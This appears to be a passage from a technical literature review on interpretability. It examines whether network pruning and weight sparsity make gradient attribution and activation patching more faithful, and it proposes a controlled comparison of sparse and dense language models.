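There is some evidence that removing active routes improves gradient attribution. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) removes the neurons less relevant to each image before taking the gradient. Moderate pruning improved results on ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, but excessive pruning made them worse. However, the gradients describe the pruned network rather than the original, and removing more than 80% of the neurons changed the output substantially.

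Permanent pruning has given mixed results. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) finds that plain gradients did better on a deletion test after light to moderate pruning, with the largest gain at about 20%. Integrated gradients improved only with heavier pruning. Zhang also found better deletion scores after pruning, but the pruned networks lost more confidence even when pixels were removed in random order. A steeper fall in confidence can therefore reflect a more fragile network rather than a better attribution map.

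In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set individual weights in language models to zero and had another model write a rule for when each weight matters. A weight passed if its rule accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text and applied to no more than half of the tokens. Among nonzero weights, 9.6% passed in a sparse model and 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. This is encouraging for sparse training, although over 90% of the sparse model's nonzero weights still failed. The test also leaves all other weights intact, so it can miss a weight's role if other weights compensate for its removal.

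Pruning can also change the scores themselves. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that, after GPT-2 was pruned, activation patching had a larger effect for some groups of heads in the indirect object circuit. The paper's explanation is disinhibition, meaning that pruning weakened components that had opposed those heads. A larger score after pruning therefore may not describe the original network more accurately.

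Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits by training masks than by selecting the components with the highest gradient scores. This hints that attribution remains difficult in their sparse models, since the gradient scores evidently didn't fully capture which components work well together. It doesn't show whether gradients capture this better in sparse models than in dense ones.

No published study seems to have compared attribution error or interaction in equally capable sparse and dense language models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured interactions in ordinary GPT-2 models and found very few in compiled Tracr programs, but the two kinds of network differ in many ways besides their number of connections.

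A direct comparison would use a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and similar loss on the same task, and run both on the same clean and corrupted prompts. For each head and MLP, researchers could measure the interaction with its bypass as a share of the total change in the metric. They could also compare attribution patching with activation patching, and the summed effects of ablating components one at a time with the effect of ablating them together. If the sparse model had smaller circuits but equally large interactions and errors, it would be no easier to attribute, even though it would be easier to read.
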